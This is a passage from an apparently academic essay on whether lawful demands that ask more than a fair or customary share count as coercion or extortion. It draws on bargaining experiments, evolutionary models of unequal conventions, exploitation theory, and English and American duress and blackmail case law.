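The surveys record what people said about an imaginary store, and someone who calls $20 unfair may still buy the shovel. They also can't show that the usual price is fair. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler say that people accept a reference transaction because it is normal, which doesn't make it just. They add that terms that seem unfair at first can become the reference over time.

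### Crop shares in Illinois

Actual contracts show the influence of custom. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, the economists Peyton Young and Mary Burke (2001) studied Illinois farms where tenants pay the landlord with a share of the crop. A contract could set any percentage, but nearly all used one of three splits: half each, three fifths to two fifths, or two thirds to one third. Farms in the north of the state usually split the crop equally, while in the south the tenant usually got the larger share.

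Young and Burke found that soil quality varied a great deal from farm to farm within a region, but the shares hardly varied at all. Ordinary economic reasoning suggests that owners of better land should be able to ask for a larger share, because their land contributes more to the harvest. Suppose one farm yields crops worth $400 an acre and its neighbour $300, for the same work. If both contracts split the crop in half, the first tenant earns $200 an acre and the second $150, although the first landlord could probably find a tenant willing to take less.

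Landlords get a larger share in the north, where the soil is better on average. The customary share seems to depend on the overall quality of the region's land, and it applies to good and bad farms alike.

A landlord in the north who asked for 60 percent would be asking for more than the local share, while it would be normal for a tenant in the south to expect 60 percent. This is the clearest case here of a group with a definite share to compare a demand against. But we can't tell from the contracts why people keep to that share. They may think half is fair, they may want to avoid arguing, or landlords who ask for more may have trouble finding tenants. Landlords and tenants can also compensate for a fixed share through other terms, such as who pays for seed and fertiliser.

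### How a convention can settle on unequal shares

Some theorists trace fair offers to evolution. Schank and Miller simulated people who live in small groups, inherit their bargaining strategies and have to wait between births. These people came to offer well above the minimum and to accept less than they offered, much as real players do. This might explain a general human tendency, but it can't explain why one half of Illinois splits crops differently from the other.

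To explain differences like that, theorists usually start from a game in which two people each demand a share of something. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. As in the ultimatum game, any division of the whole can be an equilibrium.

Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) adds memory. Landlords and tenants meet at random. Each remembers some of the other side's past demands and, apart from an occasional mistake, makes the demand that would do best against them. If landlords remember tenants asking for half, they ask for half too, and the next tenants remember that. This forms a custom that nobody chose. Mistakes upset some customs more easily than others, and in the long run the custom that lasts longest is close to Nash's solution if both sides are equally well informed. A side that knows more precedents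 gets more. If people sometimes change sides, so that tenants become landlords, the lasting custom is half each.

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young (2001) allowed only demands of 30, 50 or 70 percent. A player who remembers ten opponents all demanding 30 does best by demanding 70. If three of the ten had demanded 50 by mistake, demanding 70 would earn 49 on average and demanding 50 would earn 50, so the player would do better to lower the demand to 50. If the custom were equal division, five of the ten opponents would have to demand 70 by mistake before lowering the demand to 30 was clearly better. An equal custom is therefore harder to dislodge than an unequal one.

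But that changes when people can tell each other apart. Axtell, Epstein and Young gave each simulated person one of two colours, which had no effect on what anyone could do, and let them remember each colour's demands separately. If people of one colour happened to be more aggressive early on, the others learned to expect it and gave way, so aggressive demands succeeded. The simulation could settle for a very long time into a state in which people of one colour always took 70 percent when dealing with the other, while people of the same colour split things equally among themselves.

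In *The Origins of Unfairness*, Cailin O'Connor (2019) uses models of this kind to show that categories such as gender or race can produce unequal shares even when no one is prejudiced. A difference in group size can be enough. If a minority makes up a tenth of a population that mixes freely, its members meet the majority in nine of every ten encounters, while majority members meet the minority in only one. The minority therefore learns faster how to deal with the other group.

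Learning fast can be a disadvantage. Suppose people can demand 40, 50 or 60 and begin by choosing at random. Demanding 40 always succeeds. Demanding 50 succeeds two times in three and earns 33 on average, while demanding 60 succeeds one time in three and earns 20. The minority soon learns to ask for 40, and the majority, which adjusts more slowly, learns that it can get 60. Fast learners can instead have the advantage if the smallest demand is very low. With demands of 10, 50 and 90, asking for 10 is the worst choice at the start, so they have no reason to settle for it. O'Connor also finds that when groups differ in what they get if bargaining fails, the group with the better fallback tends to end up with more.

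None of these models reconstructs the history of an actual custom, and the results depend on which demands the modeller allows and how people learn. Unlike the players in the experiments, the simulated people never turn down a gain because it is unfair. The models can explain how a 70–30 split becomes what everyone expects, but not how anyone on the losing side comes to call it fair. That requires a further step, such as the slow acceptance that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler describe. If that happens, the fair-share view faces the same difficulty as with the better thief in Tatur's model, the difficulty of deciding whether a custom with such an origin can set the standard.

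## Step four: comparing the demand with the fair share

By most of the standards in step three, $7,500 is too much for the car. The seller wants five sixths of the gain, whereas proposers in ultimatum games usually keep about three fifths. According to the fair-share view, asking for too much turns "no sale" into a threat, because when someone backs a demand with a refusal they are legally free to make, people experience and treat the demand as coercive if it seeks more than the accepted fair share.

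### The letters and the MacGuffin

*Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong, 2013), a post on LessWrong, describes two cases. The first is textbook blackmail. Two people have had an affair, and one of them has kept the letters that prove it. Publishing the letters would hurt both, but he commits himself to publishing them unless the other pays. In the second case, the same man owns an object that is worth £9 to him, and he commits himself to rejecting any offer of £10 or less.

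The two cases have the same formal structure. In both, the speaker commits himself to something that would hurt him, and that he wouldn't do if he knew the other person would never give in. He would lose 50p by turning down £9.50 for the MacGuffin, and his good name by publishing the letters. In both, the other person would rather he had made no such commitment. Armstrong then supposes that the owner paid £500 for the MacGuffin and that the buyer values it at £1,000. The structure is still the same, but holding out for more than £10 now seems entirely reasonable. Armstrong couldn't say formally what the difference was. He was looking for decision rules that would resist blackmail without ruling out negotiation, so he wanted to know.

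One reader, Richard Kennaway, gave the obvious answer that the blackmailer takes away the status quo, while the owner of the MacGuffin leaves it in place and adds an option. Armstrong replied that a commitment to reject offers also leaves the buyer worse off than he would have been without it, so the difference looked like one of degree.

Another reader, Oscar Cunningham, treated both cases as dividing a gain. If the MacGuffin is worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to the buyer, a sale creates a gain of £991 for them to share. Destroying the letters also creates a gain, compared with publishing them. Suppose publication would cost the holder £200 and the other person £1,000. Destroying the letters then saves them £1,200 in total. An equal split gives each £600, so the other person pays the holder £400.

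Hardly anyone thinks a blackmailer is due £400. Cunningham explains this by saying the letters have an obvious Schelling point, an outcome people expect each other to settle on because it stands out. Here that outcome is for the holder to destroy the letters and ask for nothing, so each person keeps what he or she has saved. Any payment would give the holder more than that. No similar Schelling point sets the MacGuffin owner's share at zero, and a price just above £10 gives him little more than £1 of the £991.

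The calculation in step three used publication as the disagreement point, so the blackmail would have counted as acceptable. The basis for condemning it is a shared expectation about who owes what to whom.

### How rejecting an offer feels

A reader called wedrifid gave Armstrong a more psychological answer, that "extortion" is how deciding to reject an ultimatum offer feels from the inside. Someone who gets a very low offer usually thinks "this person is extorting me" rather than "this is below my threshold", and gets ready to give up money to stop it. On this account, the word expresses a decision to refuse and need not correspond to any feature of the payoffs. Wedrifid called the definition about two-thirds serious.

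In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Nesov (2010) similarly proposed that "blackmail" is how it feels when your mind recommends not cooperating, after reasoning you can't observe.

If the payoffs don't distinguish the two cases, social norms might, as wedrifid suggested. In wedrifid's culture, people don't have to sell at the lowest price they would accept, but they consider exposing someone's shameful secrets an act of aggression. Readers of Nesov's post offered more examples. A woman who demands money from her husband for staying faithful is extorting it, because she is supposed to be faithful. But if she wants a divorce and would otherwise leave, she may let him pay her to stay. One reader described the general idea as demanding more for something you should do for less, or demanding anything for something you should do for free.

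Another reader suggested a norm that would explain some of these judgments: if you can make someone better off without giving anything up, you should. It would account for the anger at nineteenth-century railway companies that fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches to push passengers into second class. It also distinguishes the letters from the MacGuffin, because the holder of the letters gives up nothing by keeping the affair quiet, while the owner of the MacGuffin gives up something he values.

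The fair-share view explains why, in step two, a responder who insisted on half seemed different from one who held out for nine tenths, although both used the same tactic. Under a norm of equal division, a proposer who gives in to the first responder still gets his fair share. In a game over $3,000, giving in to the second costs him $1,200 of his $1,500 share, so only the second responder is making a threat. Among people who consider a third the normal share for responders, however, the demand for half would also be a threat.

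The account is too simple as psychology. People can pay a blackmailer while calling it blackmail, as wedrifid admitted. They can also reject an offer without accusing anyone. A shopper who walks away from an overpriced sofa has turned down a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but probably thinks only that the shop is expensive.

A further comment on Nesov's post helps explain why an expensive shop doesn't feel like a blackmailer. Paying a blackmailer encourages people to dig up more secrets, whereas paying for a MacGuffin encourages them to bring you other things you want. Another reader concluded that you want someone who makes threats to pick another target, but a trader to pick you. The car buyer gains $500 even at the seller's price, so he has reason to be glad she chose him. By this test her demand is trade, however greedy, which seems the best reason to doubt that a high price can coerce by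 itself.

### When less would have been enough

Elhauge also thinks the size of a demand matters, but he judges it by what the speaker would have accepted, not by anyone's feelings. A supplier who refuses to perform at the old price may be giving a warning, but if the supplier insists on a huge increase when it would have performed for a smaller one, it is making a contrived threat.

His example comes from the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. A supplier has agreed to sell metal castings for 50 cents each. The price of the metal rises, and the supplier refuses to deliver unless the buyer pays 75 cents. Rivals sell the same castings for 55 cents, but the buyer would have to wait several months for them.

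| The supplier's position | Would it refuse even if it couldn't make threats? | Elhauge's classification |
|---|---|---|
| "Not at 50 cents" | Quite possibly, because metal costs more | May be a warning |
| "Not below 55 cents" | Possibly, since rivals facing the same metal prices charge this | May be a warning |
| "Not below 75 cents" | Probably not, because it would supply for about 55 | Contrived threat |

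The caterer in step two can go wrong in the same way. She has another job waiting and needs $3,600 to make cooking for the wedding worthwhile, so she is telling the truth when she says she won't do it for $3,000. If she says she won't do it for less than $4,000, the last $400 of her demand is contrived.

In contract law, courts ask whether a change to a contract is fair. Elhauge defines a fair increase narrowly, as no more than the minimum that makes the supplier willing to perform. This can be very different from an equal split. Suppose the buyer needs castings at once and each is worth 95 cents to him. Both sides then gain from any price between 55 and 95 cents. An equal split of that gain would set the price at 75 cents, which is the demand Elhauge condemns.

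The two standards also give different answers for the car. In the last row of the table, the seller has already agreed to sell for $6,500 and could back out without paying anything. When there is a dealer, equal division means splitting what remains above the dealer's offer.

| Situation | Least the seller needs | Equal division | How far $7,500 exceeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale, no other buyer | $5,000 | $6,500 | $2,500 and $1,000 |
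| First sale, a dealer offers $6,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 | $1,500 and $500 |
| Sale agreed at $6,500, then a dealer offers $6,800 | $6,800 | $7,400 | $700 and $100 |

Elhauge's standard makes most sense in the last row. The buyer and seller divided the gain when they agreed on $6,500, so the only reason to reopen the price is that the seller would now rather leave, and $6,800 removes that reason. In a first sale, the gain hasn't been divided yet, so holding the seller to the least she needs would give the buyer the whole $3,000, which Elhauge doesn't propose. His argument therefore only partly supports the fair-share view. It shows how asking for too much can turn an honest refusal into a contrived threat, but it gives no way to tell how much is too much without an earlier agreement or a usual price.

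### Extorting fair treatment

A demand can be fair and still meet the formal conditions for extortion. Armstrong gives the example of the American civil rights movement's boycotts, many of which would count as extortion under some choices of default. Suppose Black passengers stop using a segregated bus line until it lets them sit where they like. The company loses fares and the passengers have to walk. If the default is segregated buses running as usual, the passengers are hurting themselves in order to hurt the company, and they would stop if it gave in. If the default is a bus line that treats everyone alike, the company loses nothing it was entitled to by giving in.

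On the fair-share view, the passengers are not at fault, because they ask for no more than they are due and because customers may take their business elsewhere, as in Dougherty's nightclub example. That seems to give the view an advantage here. But the claim under test refers to the *accepted* share, and the people who ran segregated buses had accepted a different one, by which the passengers were asking for too much.

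The reverse problem is a tiny demand that still looks like blackmail. Armstrong suggests that the holder of the letters might offer to return them in exchange for only an evening spent talking the matter over. Yudkowsky answers that this is still blackmail in the formal sense, because the holder wouldn't bother if people ignored such threats. A defender of the fair-share view can agree, because when the accepted share is nothing, even an evening is too much. But the view then depends almost entirely on knowing when the accepted share is nothing, and the size of the demand no longer helps with that.

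### Prices that exploit without coercing

Someone can agree that $7,500 is unfair but call it exploitation rather than coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), Wertheimer pointed out that both sides can gain from an exploitative deal. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if nobody had sold her any, but worse off than if she had paid a fair price.

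The distinction between exploitation and coercion matters because exploitation, unlike coercion, has no settled effect on consent, and philosophers disagree about whether the state should interfere with an unfair deal that both sides want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition by the philosopher Stanley Benn, who held that a person isn't exploited if they get what they desperately need "at a fair and reasonable price". The fair-share view tests for coercion in the same way, by asking whether the price is fair, so it may be an account of exploitation rather than coercion.

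Defenders can reply that coercion and exploitation overlap. If the water seller has a duty to help the hiker, then on many accounts he coerces her when he withholds the water to make her pay, and exploits her when he profits from it. This reply applies to emergencies but not to the used car, which the seller has no duty to sell.

The desert case is also a problem for equal division. If the hiker values her life at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller, the sale creates a gain of about $1 million. By charging $1,000, he takes only 0.1 percent of it. Equal division would have let him ask for $500,000, so by that standard the hiker has taken too much. Armstrong imagined nearly the opposite split, in which the owner of a bauble that can save a civilisation refuses any offer below 99.9 percent of everything the civilisation is worth. Both sellers seem to be profiteering,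 even though the first takes almost none of the gain and the second takes almost all of it, so people can't be objecting to the share of the surplus in both cases.

Wertheimer instead used the price the goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's predicament. Water is cheap in such a market, so $1,000 is far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds an earlier version of this standard in the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near-famine than in Ostend, because that was the going price there. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100.

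This is close to the reference prices that shoppers use, and it explains the anger at the water seller better than equal division does. It doesn't help with the car, because the $3,000 gain exists only between this buyer and this seller, and imagining many competitors for either of them changes the case.

A second difficulty is whether the unfair price is wrong at all. The seller is free to keep her car, in which case the buyer gains nothing, but if she sells it for $7,500 he gains $500. The non-worseness claim, as philosophers call it, says that if you are free not to deal with someone, a deal that benefits you both, that you both accept and that harms nobody else can't be morally worse than no deal. Most writers on exploitation reject it. One can also accept it and conclude that doing nothing is worse than people suppose. That sounds right for the hiker, since someone who walks past her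 with spare water behaves terribly, but it would be odd to blame the seller for keeping her car.

Ferguson notes in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that most accounts attribute the wrong of exploitation to unfairness, and he argues that they can't support this claim. In earlier work that the encyclopedia describes, he observed that unfair deals are probably everywhere and that we often can't tell which side has gained too much. He therefore added the condition that exploiters must believe, or be negligent in not believing, that their gains wrong the other person. If he is right, a seller who sincerely believes after careful thought that $7,500 is fair isn't exploiting the buyer, even if she is mistaken about the price.

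### Whether the definition is circular

Nesov saw that his own account couldn't guide anyone. If blackmail is whatever your mind tells you not to respond to, "Don't respond to blackmail" just means refusing whatever you feel like refusing. He later welcomed the comparison with the ultimatum game because it seemed to replace a vague feeling with a definite structure. But the game's rules specify what happens after a rejection without defining a fair split, so the responder still has to decide which offers deserve rejection.

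The fair-share view can avoid this circle if we can identify the share without first deciding what counts as a threat, and sometimes we can. For example, an observer could record the usual crop shares in northern Illinois, or divide a known surplus equally, without having any opinion about coercion.

The argument becomes circular again when "fair" means "free from improper pressure". Wertheimer's imaginary market excludes undue pressure, so we can't use its prices to find out which pressures are undue. The disagreement point raises the same problem. To avoid results like the $6,900 price in step three or the £400 for the letters, we have to remove the threatened harm from the starting point before dividing anything, which means judging that the speaker wasn't entitled to threaten it. Someone who makes that judgment openly in step one avoids the circle, but they have then used the baseline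 to condemn the blackmailer before calculating any share.

### When the custom is unjust

Suppose that people from one group always take 70 percent when they deal with people from another, as in the simulations of coloured players. A woman from the second group says "half, or no deal". That is 20 percentage points more than custom gives her. The fair-share view predicts that people in the first group will feel threatened and call her an extortionist. That prediction is quite plausible, but "extortionist" is an absurd judgment of her conduct. She may decline to trade on bad terms, and a bad custom gives nobody a right to her cooperation. The custom also doesn't excuse a person from the first group who insists on the usual 70 percent.

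Bargaining rules can have the same fault even when no custom is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled. She needs cash immediately and has only her phone to sell. With time she might get as much as $1,000 for it, but the one buyer she can find will pay at most $200, and she is desperate enough to accept $100. Under Nash's solution, the price is $150. A buyer who insists on that price asks for exactly his share under the rule, even though the burglary created his advantage.

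On the philosopher Hillel Steiner's account, one person exploits another when an earlier injustice lets the first gain more, and makes the second gain less, than they otherwise would have. A wage of $2 an hour is exploitative if someone has unjustly taken away the worker's other chances of a job, but not if the worker merely has few skills that employers want. Critics such as Matt Zwolinski reply that a rescuer who demands everything a lost hiker owns can exploit her even if she got lost through her own bad planning. An earlier injustice can therefore be a reason to reject a share, but its absence doesn't show that the share is acceptable.

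Defenders could drop the word "accepted" and say that a demand is coercive when it exceeds the share that is really fair. The demand of the woman who asks for half would then not count as coercive. But this change gives up the view's main attraction, that we could discover the standard by watching what people do, and it reopens every dispute from step three about the right rule.

### A narrower claim

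Only a weaker version of the original claim holds as a description. Where a group has a definite norm for a kind of deal, people tend to resent and resist demands that exceed it, and some will call them extortion. This happens whether or not the norm is just, so the accusation is evidence of what the accuser expected but little evidence of what anyone was owed.

Comparing a demand with the fair share is a sound way to judge it only when the target is already entitled to reasonable terms, and that entitlement has to rest on more than custom. A contract or a duty to rescue can supply it. Such entitlements often don't set an exact price, and the fair share then limits what can be asked. A rescuer may ask for his expenses and perhaps something for his trouble, but if he demands $10,000 to pull a swimmer out of a lake, he is using the danger of drowning to get money he isn't due. By the same reasoning,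 the castings supplier may ask for 55 cents but not 75.

Under Dougherty's Complaint Principle, the car seller who asks for $7,500 is driving a hard bargain rather than making a threat, because the buyer can't complain about "no sale" on the ground that the price was too high. He can complain about the price itself, but nobody owed him a car. If she had promised him the car for $6,500, she would be using the same words to threaten to take away something he was already due.

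## How courts treat lawful threats that ask too much

Judges have decided many disputes over demands like the car seller's, usually because somebody gave in and later refused to pay or wanted the money back. The legal name for this complaint is duress, and it makes a contract voidable, meaning the victim can choose to cancel it. Threats to do something unlawful are easy to condemn, so the hard cases concern threats to do something lawful, such as refusing to sell.

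### The American rule on unfair terms

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out a detailed rule in its second *Restatement of Contracts* (1981). Under section 175, a party can cancel a contract if they agreed to it because of an improper threat by the other side that left them no reasonable alternative.

Section 176 defines an improper threat. Some threats are improper however fair the resulting deal is:

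- a threat to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as damaging someone's property), or a threat that would itself be a crime or a tort if the speaker obtained property by it
- a threat of criminal prosecution
- a threat to sue, made in bad faith
- a threat that breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the target

Other threats are improper only if the resulting exchange is not on fair terms and at least one further condition holds:

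- The threatened act would harm the target without significantly benefiting the speaker.
- The speaker's earlier unfair dealing made the threat significantly more effective.
- The speaker is otherwise using power for illegitimate ends.

A seller who says "$6,500 or I slash your tyres" is threatening a tort, so the threat is improper even though her price is fair. If she threatens only to refuse the sale, a court can consider whether $7,500 is unfair, but the buyer must also prove one of the three further conditions. The Institute's commentary says that every offer implies a threat to refuse other terms, and treats this as a normal part of bargaining.

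The further conditions change the outcome in the Institute's illustrations. In one, a supplier misleads a regular customer into expecting the usual price until it is too late to buy elsewhere, then demands far more. The customer can cancel the resulting contract. But if the supplier merely discovers that the goods are scarce and the customer needs them urgently, the contract stands, even at the same high price.

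In another illustration, a municipal water company won't supply a developer unless he pays far more than similar customers for an extension of the mains. He can cancel the contract too, because the company is misusing its power over the water supply. The court can judge the company's price against what other customers pay. The car seller has no other customers and no duty to serve the public, so it is much harder to say she is using her power for illegitimate ends.

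### Raising the price after a deal

In the spring of 1900, fishermen signed on in San Francisco to work a season for the Alaska Packers' Association at Pyramid Harbor, Alaska. The company promised them $50 or $60 each, plus two cents for every red salmon they caught. Soon after arriving, they stopped work and demanded $100 each. The company had about $150,000 invested in its cannery, the season was short, and no replacement crew could arrive in time. The local superintendent signed a new contract for $100, and the men went back to work. The company later refused to pay the extra money.

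In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. The fishermen had promised only the work they already owed under the first contract, so they had given nothing in return for the higher pay. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether $100 was a fair wage. The fishermen also complained that the company had given them bad nets, which would have reduced their catch, but the trial judge didn't accept this.

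The nets might matter more today because, as Elhauge explains, American courts can now enforce a one-sided change to a services contract if it is fair in view of circumstances the parties didn't anticipate. The party asking for more needs an objective reason to reopen the deal, and wanting more money is not enough.

*Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971) was a duress case. Loral had a $6 million contract to supply the US Navy with radar sets, and Austin made some of the gear parts. When Loral won a second Navy contract, Austin wanted to supply all 40 kinds of gear part for it, but Loral would order only those on which Austin was the lowest bidder. Austin then stopped delivering under the first contract until Loral agreed to give it the whole second order and to pay higher prices under the first, even for parts already delivered. Loral had tried ten other manufacturers, but none could deliver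 in time.

After the last delivery, Loral sued to recover the $22,250 in price increases. New York's highest court ruled in its favour because Austin had threatened to break a contract and Loral had no reasonable way to replace the parts. The judges held Austin to the agreed price, which it had no right to exceed by stopping work, and didn't calculate what a fair increase would have been.

### Buying and lending in an emergency

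When the parties have no earlier contract, the court has to find another standard for judging the price or let it stand. In August 1849 the whaling ship *Richmond* ran aground near the Bering Strait, full of oil, with the Arctic winter approaching. Its captain held an auction on the spot, and the captains of three nearby whaling ships bid a dollar a barrel or less for as much oil as their ships could hold. One of them bought the *Richmond* for $5.

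The *Richmond*'s owners sued, and in *Post v. Jones* (1857) the US Supreme Court set the sale aside. It found that there was "no market, no money, no competition", and that the *Richmond*'s captain had to take whatever the others offered. The Court treated the buyers as rescuers, who had earned a reward for saving the oil but could not keep all of it.

Selling at a dollar a barrel left the owners better off than losing the oil in the Arctic. The Court still awarded them more, so it rejected the idea that a deal is acceptable whenever both sides gain and the buyer was free to sail away.

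By contrast, a Texas appeals court enforced the contract in *Batsakis v. Demotsis* (1949). In April 1942, during the German occupation of Greece, Eugenia Demotsis urgently needed money to support her family. George Batsakis gave her 500,000 drachmas, which she later said were worth $25. In return, she signed a letter acknowledging a loan of $2,000 and promising to repay it with 8 percent interest. The trial court awarded Batsakis only $750 plus interest. The appeals court raised this to the full $2,000 plus interest, holding that a bad exchange rate doesn't cancel a contract and that she had received the drachmas she bargained for.

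Demotsis argued that she had received too little in return for her promise, not that Batsakis had put her under duress. The case therefore shows that a very lopsided price doesn't void a contract by itself, but it leaves open how the court would have ruled on duress. The fair price of the loan is uncertain, because a wartime lender in Greece ran a serious risk of never being repaid. But the judges enforced a demand for up to 80 times what she received without asking how much of it was payment for that risk.

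### A default price for a rescue

The stranded whalers had a better claim than Demotsis because maritime law already provided for a payment, called salvage, to people who save ships or cargo. A captain and a rescuer can agree on a price beforehand, but a court can change it, so the rescuer can't rely on getting whatever a desperate captain promises.

In the 1903 English case *The Port Caledonia and the Anna*, a tug master found two ships in danger during a storm. His terms were "£1,000 or no rope". The captain accepted, but the court refused to enforce the price and awarded the tug £200.

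Under the International Convention on Salvage of 1989, judges can set the reward by considering the value of the property saved, the danger, the rescuers' skill and expenses, and the time they spent. The reward can't exceed the value of what they saved. The size of the gain is only one consideration, so this method differs from splitting the surplus equally. Judges also award more than the least a passing ship would accept, to give rescuers a reason to keep tugs ready.

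As Tamblyn points out in *Contracting under Lawful Act Duress* (2010), courts in salvage cases can also raise the price when the agreed payment is far too small, and they can change a contract that nobody made under threat. He concludes that salvage is a poor model for duress. But it is a good model for measuring a demand, because it gives a price that doesn't depend on how desperate the captain was.

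The Convention does not, however, entitle rescuers to payment from the people whose lives they save, and Tamblyn notes that British law makes it a crime to leave someone in danger of being lost at sea when it is safe to help. If the passer-by who wanted $10,000 from a drowning swimmer were the master of a ship at sea, the swimmer would owe him nothing.

### English judges and the demand in bad faith

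English law has no general rule against taking advantage of stronger bargaining power. Courts can cancel a contract made under a threat to do something lawful, but they rarely do. The leading case involved Times Travel, a travel agent in Birmingham that mostly sold tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline flying directly between Britain and Pakistan.

Several agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline cut one agent, Times Travel, from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60 and gave notice that it would end their contract. Both steps were lawful, but together they would have put Times Travel out of business. The agent signed a new contract giving up its claims for past commission, the largest worth more than £1.2 million. The trial judge later found that the airline had owed most of this money but had genuinely believed it didn't.

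In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), all five judges of the UK Supreme Court ruled for the airline. Hodge and Burrows, who wrote the two judgments, agreed that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress. They also agreed that the court should then consider whether the person making the threat can justify the demand, and that commercial self-interest is normally enough justification.

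The judges disagreed about whether Times Travel could have cancelled the agreement if the airline had known that it owed the money. Lord Burrows would have allowed it. He thought a demand to give up a claim is unjustified if the person making it doesn't genuinely believe they have a defence and has deliberately made the target more vulnerable. Lord Hodge, whose judgment the other three judges joined, thought that dishonesty about the debt was not enough. The airline would also have had to use reprehensible means to make Times Travel vulnerable, and he considered cutting the ticket allocation only a tough use of its monopoly.

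They also disagreed about an older case, *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994). A cigarette supplier demanded £17,000 from a customer for a stolen delivery and threatened to stop giving it credit. The supplier honestly but wrongly believed that the customer owed the money, and the court let the supplier keep the payment.

| Situation | Lord Hodge | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| The airline honestly thinks it owes nothing | contract stands | contract stands |
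| The airline knows it owes the commission | contract stands | agent can cancel |
| The cigarette supplier knows the customer owes nothing | supplier keeps the £17,000 | customer gets it back |
| A seller demands a very high price for a new sale | contract stands | contract stands |

Lord Hodge saw no difference in principle between the dishonest demands and the high price, because in each case one side uses its bargaining power to get something it has no right to yet. Lord Burrows answered that only the dishonest demands involve lying about an existing right. He also thought "reprehensible" was too vague a standard for businesses to rely on. His test seems easier to apply, but it covers very few cases. Neither judge would help a car buyer whose only complaint is that the seller asked for too much.

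The claims that have succeeded involved worse conduct. In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), the former chairman of a collapsed company used forgery and false evidence to obstruct its liquidators until they agreed not to pursue him. In a 2012 case about the ship *Cenk Kaptanoglu*, the owners broke a contract to carry scrap metal, then promised a replacement ship and full compensation. Once the customer had run out of time to look elsewhere, they refused to provide the ship unless the customer gave up its claim. The owners acted much like the misleading supplier in the American illustration, but the English court didn't need a separate finding that the terms were unfair.

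Lord Burrows considered a test much closer to the fair-share view. The legal scholar Hugh Beale had suggested that duress might include a lawful threat backing a demand that "goes substantially beyond what is normal or legitimate in commercial arrangements". Lord Burrows rejected this because businesses couldn't predict which demands a judge would find abnormal.

Two cases show what the English approach allows. In *Dold v Murphy*, a New Zealand case that both judges discussed, three men owned a tourism company and received an unexpectedly high offer of 112 million Australian dollars. Murphy owned 6.2 percent and refused to sell unless each of his partners paid him an extra 2 million. The court called him opportunistic and let him keep the money. In *Alf Vaughan v Royscot Trust*, which Tamblyn describes, the receivers of a company wanted to keep its hired vehicles so they could sell it as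 a going concern. The company owed £34,000 on the vehicles, but their owner demanded £82,000. The receivers paid and couldn't recover the money.

Later rulings have kept the doctrine narrow. Ukraine argued that it could cancel a $3 billion debt to Russia because of Russian trade restrictions and threats of force. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023) reports that the majority of the Supreme Court refused to treat trade restrictions as inherently illegitimate. The Court let Ukraine take its claim about threats of force to trial.

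In *GB Europe Management Services Limited v RMH Asset GmbH* (February 2026), the judge, Bird, rejected a company's claim that it had borrowed €2.5 million under duress. The company said its lender had scared off other lenders by wrongly declaring an earlier loan in default. But it had filed no witness statements, and Bird found that the default was real and that other finance was probably available. The company had also made its payments for 11 months without complaining of pressure.

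In *Shades of Legality*, Shmilovits calls the Supreme Court's definition of illegitimate pressure circular and would ask instead whether the threat corresponds to the type of transaction. This test would probably protect the car seller, since refusing to sell is the threat one expects in a sale.

### The blackmail puzzle

Blackmail is puzzling because revealing a secret and asking for money can each be lawful, yet "pay me or I'll tell" can be a crime.

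In English law, blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces, made to gain something or to cause someone a loss. Under section 21 of the Theft Act 1968, the demand is unwarranted unless the speaker believes both of these things:

1. They have reasonable grounds for making the demand.
2. The menaces are a proper means of reinforcing it.

Suppose a builder owes a customer £500, and the customer threatens to tell the builder's wife about an affair unless he pays the debt. The customer has good grounds for demanding the money, but if they know that this is an improper way to collect it, as they probably do, the demand is blackmail.

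Tamblyn describes a 1939 civil case, *Norreys v Zeffert*, in which the judge made a similar distinction. A creditor threatened to report a gambler's unpaid debt to the horse racing authorities, his social club and trade protection societies. The judge thought the creditor could properly threaten to report it to the racing authorities, who had a recognised procedure for such debts, but not to the club or the societies. The debt was the same size in each case, so the size of the demand can't explain the difference.

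American judges have treated threats of prosecution the same way. In *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke* (1954), a creditor threatened to bring criminal charges unless a debtor agreed to pay. The court held such an agreement void "even if the amount agreed to be paid was due".

The size of a demand can still be evidence. In *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* (1937), the House of Lords considered a trade association that let members who broke its rules pay a fine to stay off a blacklist. The judges decided that this was not blackmail if the association was pursuing its business interests and not merely trying to hurt the member. Lord Roche thought that an unreasonably large demand would suggest a purpose to injure. Under the 1968 Act, a huge demand can likewise make it hard to believe that the speaker thought it reasonable. But the court must decide what the speaker believed, so someone who sincerely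 holds an absurd view of what they are owed may escape conviction.

Legal scholars disagree about why blackmail should be a crime. James Lindgren argued in 1984 that the blackmailer bargains with something that belongs to other people, such as a wife's interest in learning about her husband's affair. Critics have replied that the wife may have no right to that information. Lindgren's explanation still distinguishes blackmail from a car sale, where the seller bargains with her own car.

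### Losing the right to rely on an agreement

In *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (2026), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener and the legal scholar Dennis Patterson want one explanation that covers threats to break a contract, blackmail and ordinary hard bargaining. They argue that duress depends on how a person obtained the other party's consent. On their account, someone who enforces a contract is telling the other party "you owe this to me", and needs the standing to say it. People get that standing by respecting the other party's ability to make their own decisions, and lose it if they obtain consent through improper pressure.

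Kiener and Patterson call this "disqualification", an idea they take from the seventeenth-century philosopher Samuel Pufendorf. The victim consented, but the other party can't rely on that consent. The victim can cancel the contract or restore the other party's standing by keeping it. But a victim who didn't use an adequate legal remedy available at the time, such as a court order, may lose the right to cancel.

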